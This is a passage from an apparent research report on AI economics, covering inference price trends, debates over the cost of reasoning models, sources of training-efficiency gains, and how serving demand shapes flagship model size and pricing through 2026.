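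The MIT team fitted the rise in benchmark scores twice, once letting the cost of the run vary and once holding it constant, to see how much of the progress depends on higher spending. The table converts their results into the score that a model starting at 50% would reach after a year of progress.

| Benchmark | Cost free to rise | Cost held constant | Share of progress that goes with higher cost |
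|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 79% | 66% | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 71% | 19% |
| AIME | 93% | 90% | 15% |

About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond therefore coincided with higher spending on inference. The team suggests that reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model, helped more on the other two tests.

These results are for the models that were the best value at some price. For the seven models that set records on GPQA-Diamond, holding cost constant made no difference. Cost and date rose together in that group, and seven points are too few to separate their effects, so this is weak evidence that spending doesn't matter. But it means the figure of one half describes the market as a whole and may not apply to the models at the top.

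Total spending is rising too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and OpenAI's is tripling each year. These figures cover both training and serving, so they can't show how much of any saving went into training. CatalystNeuro attributes growing spending on models to the Jevons paradox, in which people find so many new uses for a resource when it becomes cheaper that they spend more on it in total.

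There are signs that demand doesn't always keep up. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported in October that several indexes of token prices had fallen sharply in recent months, which raised doubts that demand for computing is unlimited. These indexes don't hold performance constant and none covers the whole market, so a shift to cheaper models could also lower them.

### A lasting burden or a temporary one?

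The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the rising cost of reasoning will slow AI progress. Reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them use longer answers productively, so a company has to pay for a longer answer every time it wants the benefit. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost perhaps 1% more to train than the models they started from, but needed about 30 times as much computation per answer to reach their headline scores.

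His second claim is that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. He compared two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, and in both the amount of computation increases about 100-fold:

- With 100 times more thinking per answer, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%.
- With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%.

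The second rise is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Labs could afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning while it was a small part of training. If it takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total computation for training by about 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks that leading labs were approaching this point in late 2025, and that further progress would have to come increasingly from longer thinking, which raises the cost of each answer.

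In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that longer thinking is often a more efficient use of computation than more reinforcement learning, and that newly possible tasks tend to need many steps, which makes them expensive at first. But it disputed that they stay expensive. If an AI could do a complicated piece of software work for $50,000 today, a tenfold yearly fall in cost would bring that to $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

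Epoch AI's main evidence comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million for the same score. Token use fell 8.6-fold but total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold drop in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10.

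The saving in this example came from a model that needed fewer steps. Its tokens were more expensive than the other model's, so the example doesn't fit Byrnes's account very well either. Anthropic made a similar saving when it trained Claude Sonnet 4 to reason much more briefly than Sonnet 3.7. Better training can evidently reduce how much thinking a task takes, as well as teach models to make use of more thinking.

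Epoch AI also considers the figure of 10,000 uncertain. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points, although he found roughly the same pattern in later models. The slope also depends on the training method. In one published comparison, an improved version of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much accuracy per tenfold increase in computation as a common older version, though both used much less computation than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a minor expense.

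Ord and Epoch AI are mostly talking about different buyers. A customer who always wants the best available answer faces costs that rise every year, as Ord says, while a customer with a fixed task can wait for the price to fall. A lab at the frontier resembles the first customer, but it also pays for long reasoning in training, because its reinforcement learning rollouts are produced by the same long reasoning that makes answers expensive. *The Price of Progress* therefore expects rising inference costs to make reinforcement learning slower and more expensive.

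### What longer thinking buys

OpenAI's graph gives a rough idea of what a lab gains if it spends a saving entirely on thinking time. Going from 20% to 80% is a rise of 2.77 on the logit scale for 100 times the computation, or 1.39 for each factor of ten. If tokens become s times cheaper and the model thinks s times longer for the same money,

logit(new score) = logit(old score) + 1.39 · log₁₀(s)

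| Tokens cheaper by a factor of | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (one year of better hardware) | 23% | 55% |
| 3 | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 94% |

Each further gain requires multiplying the computation used for the last one, and the gains were measured on a single model, using a mathematics test with definite answers. *Cost-of-Pass* found that two other ways of using more computation, taking a majority vote over several answers and asking the model to revise its own answer, rarely improved results enough to justify the cost.

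A lab can't apply the whole fall in prices to its best model. When a small new model matches last year's flagship, reaching the old score gets cheaper, but the current flagship costs as much to run as before. It can reason for longer at the same cost only if chips improve or the lab applies methods such as smaller caches, lower precision and speculative decoding to the flagship itself. Customers may not get even that saving until the next release, since *The Price of Progress* found only one case of a closed model changing its price.

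Thinking also consists of output tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. For open-weight models at a fixed score, they estimated that output prices fell about threefold a year, which corresponds to the second row of the table.

Having a cheap model generate more reasoning before it answers seems to work better for some tasks than for others. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, models under a tight price limit improved about as fast as more expensive ones. On GPQA-Diamond, which requires more knowledge, their progress levelled off while the more expensive models kept improving.

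Longer thinking also takes time. At 50 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 33 minutes and a million take five and a half hours. Serving more users per chip makes tokens cheaper but doesn't shorten the wait. Speculative decoding and smaller caches can reduce both the cost and the wait.

Reasoning as a whole has clearly advanced the frontier. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. The difference includes the effects of both reinforcement learning and longer answers. It may overstate both effects, because labs have put much of their effort into reasoning models.

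The price trends suggest how long such a lead lasts. If the price of a score falls 13-fold a year, an answer that costs ten times what others can afford today will be within their budget in about 11 months. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, this would take 11 months on AIME and 17 on GPQA-Diamond, and at the pace Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores, only six. Spending ten times more per answer therefore puts a user roughly six to 17 months ahead, though part of that lead comes from using a larger model rather than thinking longer. Cheaper tokens help the best models reach some results months earlier, but the lead can keep growing only if those models keep getting cheaper to run or the budget grows.

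## How much of the gain in training efficiency came from serving work?

The same training budget buys a better model each year because methods improve. Researchers have tried to measure this improvement and trace it to particular inventions. They have traced little of it to serving work, but the usual measure leaves out much of what that work could have contributed.

### A gain of 22,000

The usual measure of training efficiency gains is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the effect of a better method. This is the efficiency multiplier k from the first section.

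Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain for the whole field. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each one's size, amount of training text and loss on standard text collections, and fitted

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The first term is the error that comes from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little text. Both shrink over time as methods improve.

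By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. An extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so added compute contributed more than better methods did.

Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. Their data show no gain of even 10,000-fold, and the formula assumes that a better method helps small and large models equally.

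### Two inventions and a growing budget

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of whom belong to the MIT group that studied prices, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and undid one improvement at a time, a procedure called ablation. A better way of keeping the numbers in each layer within a stable range increased training efficiency by a factor of 1.87, a better rule for updating the parameters by 1.67, and a better way of encoding each token's position by 1.44. The other changes produced smaller gains.

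The gains also overlapped. Four changes that together should have made training 3.55 times as efficient made it only 1.33 times as efficient. Including the switch to the Transformer, the total gain was 7.9 times over an LSTM, the usual kind of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76 times, still far below 22,000.

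The missing gain seems to come from scale. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and fitted these curves, where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid:

- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget because the exponents differ. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. A thousand times more compute therefore makes the gain about seven times larger.

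A correction to how labs sized their models also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. Under their rule, a lab with 100 times more compute would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed in 2022 that both should grow equally, in this case tenfold.

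The table shows the reconstructed gain at 2023 budgets. Because gains multiply, the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts at 2 | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction therefore account for 88% of the gain. The measured yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. If a lab adopted a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then only increased its budget, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

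The total is very uncertain because the largest Transformer in these runs had only 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the curves to budgets about 100,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, although the same two inventions would still dominate. In Epoch AI's assessment, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls this a heroic extrapolation, but he now accepts that much of the gain he measured may have come from scaling up a few inventions.

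Neither of those inventions was meant to make serving cheaper. The Transformer made one part of serving harder because it has a KV cache that grows as it generates text, which an LSTM does not. Shazeer's multi-query attention and its successors were attempts to fix this problem, which came with the largest efficiency gain in the table.

The figure of 2 for mixture-of-experts is probably too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites a sevenfold gain that Tian and colleagues measured at Ant Group, and a 20-fold gain from another study. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total to about 11,800 and the share from mixture-of-experts from 9% to 21%. Mixture-of-experts would then be a major source of progress, but its inventors mostly wanted to train larger models, so little of the credit would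 go to serving work.

### What the measure leaves out

Compute-equivalent gain is measured in arithmetic operations, but most serving techniques save other things, such as time or memory. Training in 8 bits takes as many operations as training in 16, so its gain is at most 1, even if the run finishes in little more than half the time. Grouped-query attention mainly saves memory and may slightly raise the loss, so its gain could even be below 1.

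The experiments were also unsuited to finding any benefit from smaller caches, because Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, a length at which the cache hardly matters. They measured only pretraining and stopped at 2023, before reasoning models. One team member said in an online discussion that the team considers latent attention, long context and reinforcement learning important, but left them out because they wanted to account for the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

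Those omissions cover most of the areas where serving work most plausibly helped. The study is good evidence that serving techniques did little to reduce the arithmetic needed for pretraining up to 2023. It can't show whether they made training faster or reasoning affordable.

### Thirty-six innovations in two models

Another approach is to look at the methods developers used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on, including methods that save time or memory as well as those that save operations.

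Barnett sorted the innovations by type. The table regroups them by apparent purpose, which is this report's interpretation and not Barnett's. The grouping follows the stated aims of the papers discussed in earlier sections. For the other papers, it relies on titles and Barnett's categories, so checking all the original papers could move several entries.

| Apparent purpose | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
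| Cheaper or faster serving | Grouped-query attention, latent attention, LLM.int8() | 3 |
| Better training and faster serving | Multi-token prediction (two entries) | 2 |
| Faster or leaner computation for any use | FlashAttention, 8-bit number formats | 4 |
| Larger or faster training runs | Ways of spreading training over many chips, FP8-LM | 11 |
| Better models from the same budget or data | Transformer, DeepSeekMoE, Chinchilla scaling laws, removal of duplicate text | 13 |
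| New abilities | Longer context, filling gaps in text (two entries) | 3 |

Only 3 of the 36 items on the list seem to come mainly from serving work, or 5 if multi-token prediction counts. LLM.int8() is a doubtful case, because DeepSeek may have cited it by mistake. Labs training very large models evidently had enough reasons of their own to invent most of the items.

By Barnett's dates, 3 of the 21 innovations since the start of 2022 were mainly about serving, and none of the 15 earlier ones were. (Multi-query attention dates from 2019, but the list includes only its successor.) The three entries whose published experiments used the most computation are the two on multi-token prediction and the one on latent attention, all from 2024. This partly reflects their date, because experiments in general were growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Still, developers were putting substantial resources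 into methods that speed up decoding.

A count gives the Transformer and a small software improvement equal weight, so it doesn't measure how much each contributed. Barnett's list also leaves out post-training and closed models, so it misses much of the work on rollouts.

### Fourfold a year?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a higher estimate. He guessed that improvements were making a training dollar go about four times further each year. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x.

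Amodei's main point was that companies typically use savings from more efficient training to make smarter models. In his illustration, a company needs $10 million to train a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and $100 million for one that solves 60%. A twofold gain in training efficiency halves both costs. The company could keep the savings, but a smarter model is worth so much that it typically spends more on training instead, up to the limit of what it can afford.

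This is a strong argument for savings in training, but a weaker one for savings in serving, which mostly help by freeing up money. Amodei mostly describes the opposite influence, in which better training also lowers the price of answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. He does credit DeepSeek with particularly innovative work on the KV cache and mixture-of-experts, though he presents it as part of the normal trend in costs.

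Steven Byrnes thinks the fourfold figure is too high, or at least confused. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that changes to the core learning method have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, 1.5 for the improvements in the MIT ablations and 2 for methods they didn't test, which multiply to 9. That is roughly 30% to 40% a year. A fourfold gain each year would have multiplied efficiency by more than 16,000 in seven years.

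Byrnes puts quantization, FlashAttention and speculative decoding in a separate category of optimizations. They can give large gains on a particular set-up, but the gains are limited because chips can't exceed full utilization and numbers can't have less than one bit. A reader of an earlier draft gathered figures that support this. Training used 46% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers did a great deal of work in between, but much of it only kept bigger clusters from becoming less efficient.

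That work is easy to count twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a lab uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the connections between them can't keep up. Its engineers then restore the rate to 60%. The lab could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but anyone who had already assumed the new chips would run at 60% would be counting the gain again. The same can happen with quantization, when a new chip handles shorter numbers faster and the software team makes the model work with them.

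Amodei's figure is hard to test because he doesn't break it down. He seems to include hardware. If so, his estimate for everything else would be about 3, since computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. He was also describing the rate in 2025, so compounding it back to 2018 may be unfair. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has evidence that outsiders can't see. But the argument about double counting holds regardless of who makes it, and it applies particularly to techniques like low precision, whose benefits depend on new chips.

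Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73. He suggests that this 600-fold fall could come from:

- cheaper hardware (a factor of 6)
- better learning methods (5)
- optimizations (2.5)
- better data (8)

These are guesses that he chose to fit the total. If they are about right, optimizations account for 14% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, and only part of that came from serving work.

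Long context is the biggest gap in Byrnes's account. He thinks smaller caches, from multi-query to latent attention, were probably very important because they made it practical to train and run models on long texts, but he couldn't find a way to quantify their effect.

### Better data and newer estimates

In a more recent experiment, most of the gain in training efficiency came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired model designs with public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on each pairing. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year. Most of the improvement in data came from wider collection and better filtering of web pages, which have little to do with serving.

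Patel and Han found no measurable effect from grouped-query attention, as expected for a method that saves memory. They also argue that many model improvements, such as mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and FlashAttention, mattered because they made larger training runs possible. A small experiment would show almost no benefit from these methods. It may also overstate the benefit of better filtering, because large models can probably make use of text that would be wasted on a small one.

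Estimates that include post-training are much higher. Epoch AI's best guess in early 2026 was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. MIRI found that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a figure of 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study.

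Distillation, a technique that came from serving work, may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so estimates that count only the student's compute will show very fast catch-up progress. Epoch AI doubts that distillation is the full explanation, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress.

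Training and serving efficiency appear to improve at similar rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, equivalent to a factor of 2.7 a year, with the price study's factor of 3.2 for algorithms, and concludes that the two agree. But under the Chinchilla rule, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model that achieves a given result with 2.7 times less compute is only about 1.6 times smaller and cheaper to run. The other factor of 2 in the price of answers has to come from elsewhere, such as distillation, longer training of small models, or better serving methods. By this rough calculation, better training accounts for about half of the yearly algorithmic saving in serving, a much larger contribution than any of these studies finds serving work made to training efficiency.

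## Does the need to serve models cheaply hold the frontier back?

Serving many customers cheaply could also slow the frontier down. A company with many customers has a reason to build smaller models than its researchers would otherwise choose, and chips used to serve customers can't train the next model at the same time. Rough estimates suggest that each of these effects sets the frontier back by about five months of growth in computing. But customers also pay for a good part of the research.

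### How customers shrink a model

DeepMind's Chinchilla rule gives the model size with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and it ignores serving. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, extended it at Databricks. They start from DeepMind's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.336 + 410.7 / D^0.283

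No model can get below 1.69. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Many combinations of N and D give the same loss, so a lab can make up for fewer parameters with more text. For a chosen loss, Sardana and colleagues look for the combination that needs the least compute for training and serving together:

6ND + 2NM

Here M is the number of tokens the model will process for customers over its lifetime. At the best combination,

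0.336 · 406.4 / N^0.336 = (1 + M / 3D) · 0.283 · 410.7 / D^0.283

The left side is proportional to the improvement from 1% more parameters, and the right side, without the bracket, is proportional to the improvement from 1% more text. If M is zero, the two must be equal, because 1% more of either adds the same amount of training. When the model has customers, extra parameters also make every answer more expensive, so they have to improve the model by more to be worth adding.

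Under these constants, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 4.26 trillion tokens of text is optimal if nobody uses it. Its loss is 1.69 + 0.092 + 0.110, or 1.892. The usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from DeepMind's other estimates and would give it only 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the cheapest way to reach the same loss as demand grows. The row for 10 trillion tokens is from the paper, and the others come from solving the same equations.

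| Tokens served | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, relative to the 70B model | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.0 | – |
| 1 trillion | 63 billion | 4.8 trillion | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 10 trillion | 42 billion | 7.9 trillion | 1.1 | 12% |
| 100 trillion | 23 billion | 24 trillion | 1.8 | 50% |
| 1,000 trillion | 14 billion | 104 trillion | 5.0 | 74% |

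A popular model can easily reach the lower rows, given that China alone was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026.

The fourth column shows how much capability the lab gives up to serve its customers. At 100 trillion tokens, the lab uses 1.8 times as much training compute as that level of quality requires. It could have used the same compute to train a better model, but that model would be much more expensive to serve. The next table compares the choices for a lab that has to serve 100 trillion tokens, with compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

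| Model | Training | Serving | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 4.3 trillion tokens | 1.8 | 14.0 | 1.892 |
| 23 billion parameters, 24 trillion tokens | 3.3 | 4.5 | 1.892 |
| 92 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion tokens | 3.3 | 18.5 | 1.874 |
| 41 billion parameters, 31 trillion tokens | 7.6 | 8.2 | 1.863 |

Choosing the 23-billion-parameter model over the 92-billion one raises the loss by 0.018. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that frontier training runs grow by a factor of four to five each year, so growth by a factor of 1.8 takes about five months.

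The last row, however, uses the same total compute as the first but gives a clearly better model, because the lab puts everything it saves on serving back into training. A lab that must serve customers on a fixed budget therefore gets a better model if it plans for serving them. It falls behind only a lab with the same budget and no customers, which could reach a loss of 1.834.

The estimates for the smallest models in these tables are probably too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters, and found that the loss kept falling even at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But when they refitted the formula to include these long runs, it predicted a smaller benefit from extra text than DeepMind's constants do. There may also not be enough text, since 104 trillion tokens is five times what NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

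Counting FLOP has the opposite bias, because chips do much less useful arithmetic per second when they generate answers than when they train. Sardana and colleagues also calculated costs in dollars, assuming that training uses 50% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and generating answers uses 1%. Under those assumptions, serving only 10 trillion tokens is enough to make a model of about 21.5 billion parameters the best choice, cutting the total bill from $51.5 million to $23.8 million. The 1% figure is low for a provider with full batches, so the right answer for a large company probably lies between the two calculations.

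### Many attempts by a small model

Smaller models may also be better at hard problems if they can use the savings to try more often. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, tested this by giving every model the same compute for its attempts at a question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

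1 − (1 − p)^k

A small model that is right 5% of the time and has a budget for 27 attempts succeeds at least once in 75% of cases. A larger model that is right 40% of the time but has a budget for only two attempts does so in 64%.

Small models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends outperformed Chinchilla-sized models on all eight tasks when both had the same budgets for training and answering. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best Chinchilla-sized model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, though the best models then departed somewhat less from the Chinchilla rule.

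These were all tiny models on simple tasks, and a question counts as solved if any attempt is right. In practice, the right attempt has to be identified, which is easy for code with tests and hard for an essay. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, expects large models to outperform small ones once the budget for each answer is big enough, because small models may lose track during long reasoning or miss patterns that harder problems depend on. If so, designing for cheap answers holds the frontier back most on the problems where labs want to set records.

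### The years of shrinking flagships

Meta openly designed its LLaMA models for inference. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LLaMA* that for a given level of performance, the best model is the one fastest to run, even if a larger one would be cheaper to train. They trained their smallest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks.

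But Meta's largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, was trained on only 21 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the usual rule of thumb. Planning for inference changed how the small models were trained, but the flagship was about as large as it would have been if Meta had considered only training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the smaller Llama 3 models as using extra training compute to make inference cheaper. The 405-billion-parameter flagship used almost fifty times as much pretraining compute as the largest Llama 2.

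OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have made their flagship models smaller. According to Erdil, OpenAI's largest models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. If that trend had continued, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. But he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

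Neither company publishes these numbers, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil then used a model of what it costs to run GPT-4 on recent chips to estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Erdil says the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then GPT-4o would be much smaller than GPT-4.

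He gives four reasons for it:

- Demand for AI products exploded after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so labs trained smaller models for longer and probably distilled them from larger ones.
- Labs switched to the Chinchilla rule from an earlier one that favoured bigger models.
- Long reasoning made fast, cheap tokens more valuable.
- Labs began to generate some of their training text, which let them put more compute into training without making the model larger.

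Only the first depends on customers. The Chinchilla rule yields a better model for the same training budget, and a lab needs cheap tokens to generate its own rollouts and training text whether or not it sells any.

### What happened to GPT-4.5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model trained with more compute and data than any of its earlier ones. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Techzine reports that OpenAI admitted the model was very expensive and was already considering whether to keep selling it to developers. Developers lost access on 14 July, less than five months after the release, although VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* says that ChatGPT users could still choose it for the time being. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* page directs developers to GPT-4.1 or o3, whose input costs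 $2 per million tokens.

OpenAI's notice to developers, which a user quotes in *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, mentions a need to balance support for current capabilities with work on the next generation of models. OpenAI sounds short of chips or staff there. But GPT-4.5 also disappointed. It was better than GPT-4o at writing and persuasion, but Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Customers might well have paid GPT-4.5's high price if it had clearly been the best model.

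The next flagship, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a lab that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on later stages.

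OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute to run the necessary experiments, and that competition forced it to release something by the summer. Lower serving costs may have been another reason for not using a model that large, but Epoch AI doubts they mattered much, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one. On this account, commercial pressure shaped GPT-5 mostly through the release date.

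Other companies' experience suggests that OpenAI didn't give up much by waiting. According to Transformer, xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI says Meta's huge Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly beat its competitors' best models either.

### Flagships in 2026

The most capable models have become expensive again, though prices are now falling. The table shows what companies charged for a million output tokens.

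| Model | Date | Output price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | $10 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $40 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the June price as less than half that of Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model before it, so Mythos Preview must have cost over $100. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, kept the same base price but charged 75% less for input the model had already processed. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the November price. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) puts that price 20%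 below GPT-6 Astra's and describes a price war.

Both companies also sell cheaper models just below the flagship. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol at $10 per million output tokens, about a fifth of Astra's price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. A company that sells both kinds of model doesn't have to make its largest one affordable for everyone, so demand for cheap answers puts less pressure on it to keep that model small.

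Higher prices suggest larger models. Fable 5.2 costs four times as much per token as GPT-4o did two years earlier, even though hardware became about 1.4 times cheaper each year. If profit margins and serving software were the same for both models, each Fable 5.2 token would take about eight times as much computing. Margins have probably changed, so this is only weak evidence.

Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, have grown. DeepSeek's flagship grew about 2.4-fold in total parameters from V3 to V4-Pro, and Moonshot's grew 2.8-fold from Kimi K2 to K3. DeepSeek's active parameters and the arithmetic for each token grew by only a third.

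The market research firm Omdia, by contrast, found that frontier models' parameter counts have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the previous two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026). The rate may be this low because it starts from 2021, when Google's GLaM already had 1.2 trillion parameters. Five years of 5% growth would bring that to about 1.5 trillion, close to V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion. If so, the rate averages a fall in parameter counts after GPT-4 with a later recovery, and it compares a research model with products.

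There are only guesses about the size and training compute of the leading closed models. A forum discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos and 6 to 7 trillion for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates the training compute of 2026 flagships at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Thompson, who keeps a public table of model sizes, warns that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means anything from 1 to 3 trillion.

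The guess about Spud assumes that labs choose a model's size to fit their inference hardware, in this case racks with 14 to 20 TB of fast memory. At one byte per parameter, a 7-trillion-parameter model would take up half of the smaller rack's memory and leave the rest for KV caches. If labs do choose sizes this way, serving limits the size of the flagship model, but the limit rises with each generation of hardware. Reinforcement learning sets much the same limit, because its rollouts run on similar machines.

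### Chips for customers and chips for research

Serving may also hold the frontier back by using chips that could otherwise go to research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's research computing at about $5 billion in 2024, when the company spent roughly $2 billion on serving. Epoch AI has compiled figures for Anthropic from news reports, and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), from the documents they published before selling shares. The table's 2025 figure for OpenAI is a reported total of $16 billion minus a projected $9 billion for research.

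| Company and period | Research computing | Serving | Share for serving | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 29% | – |
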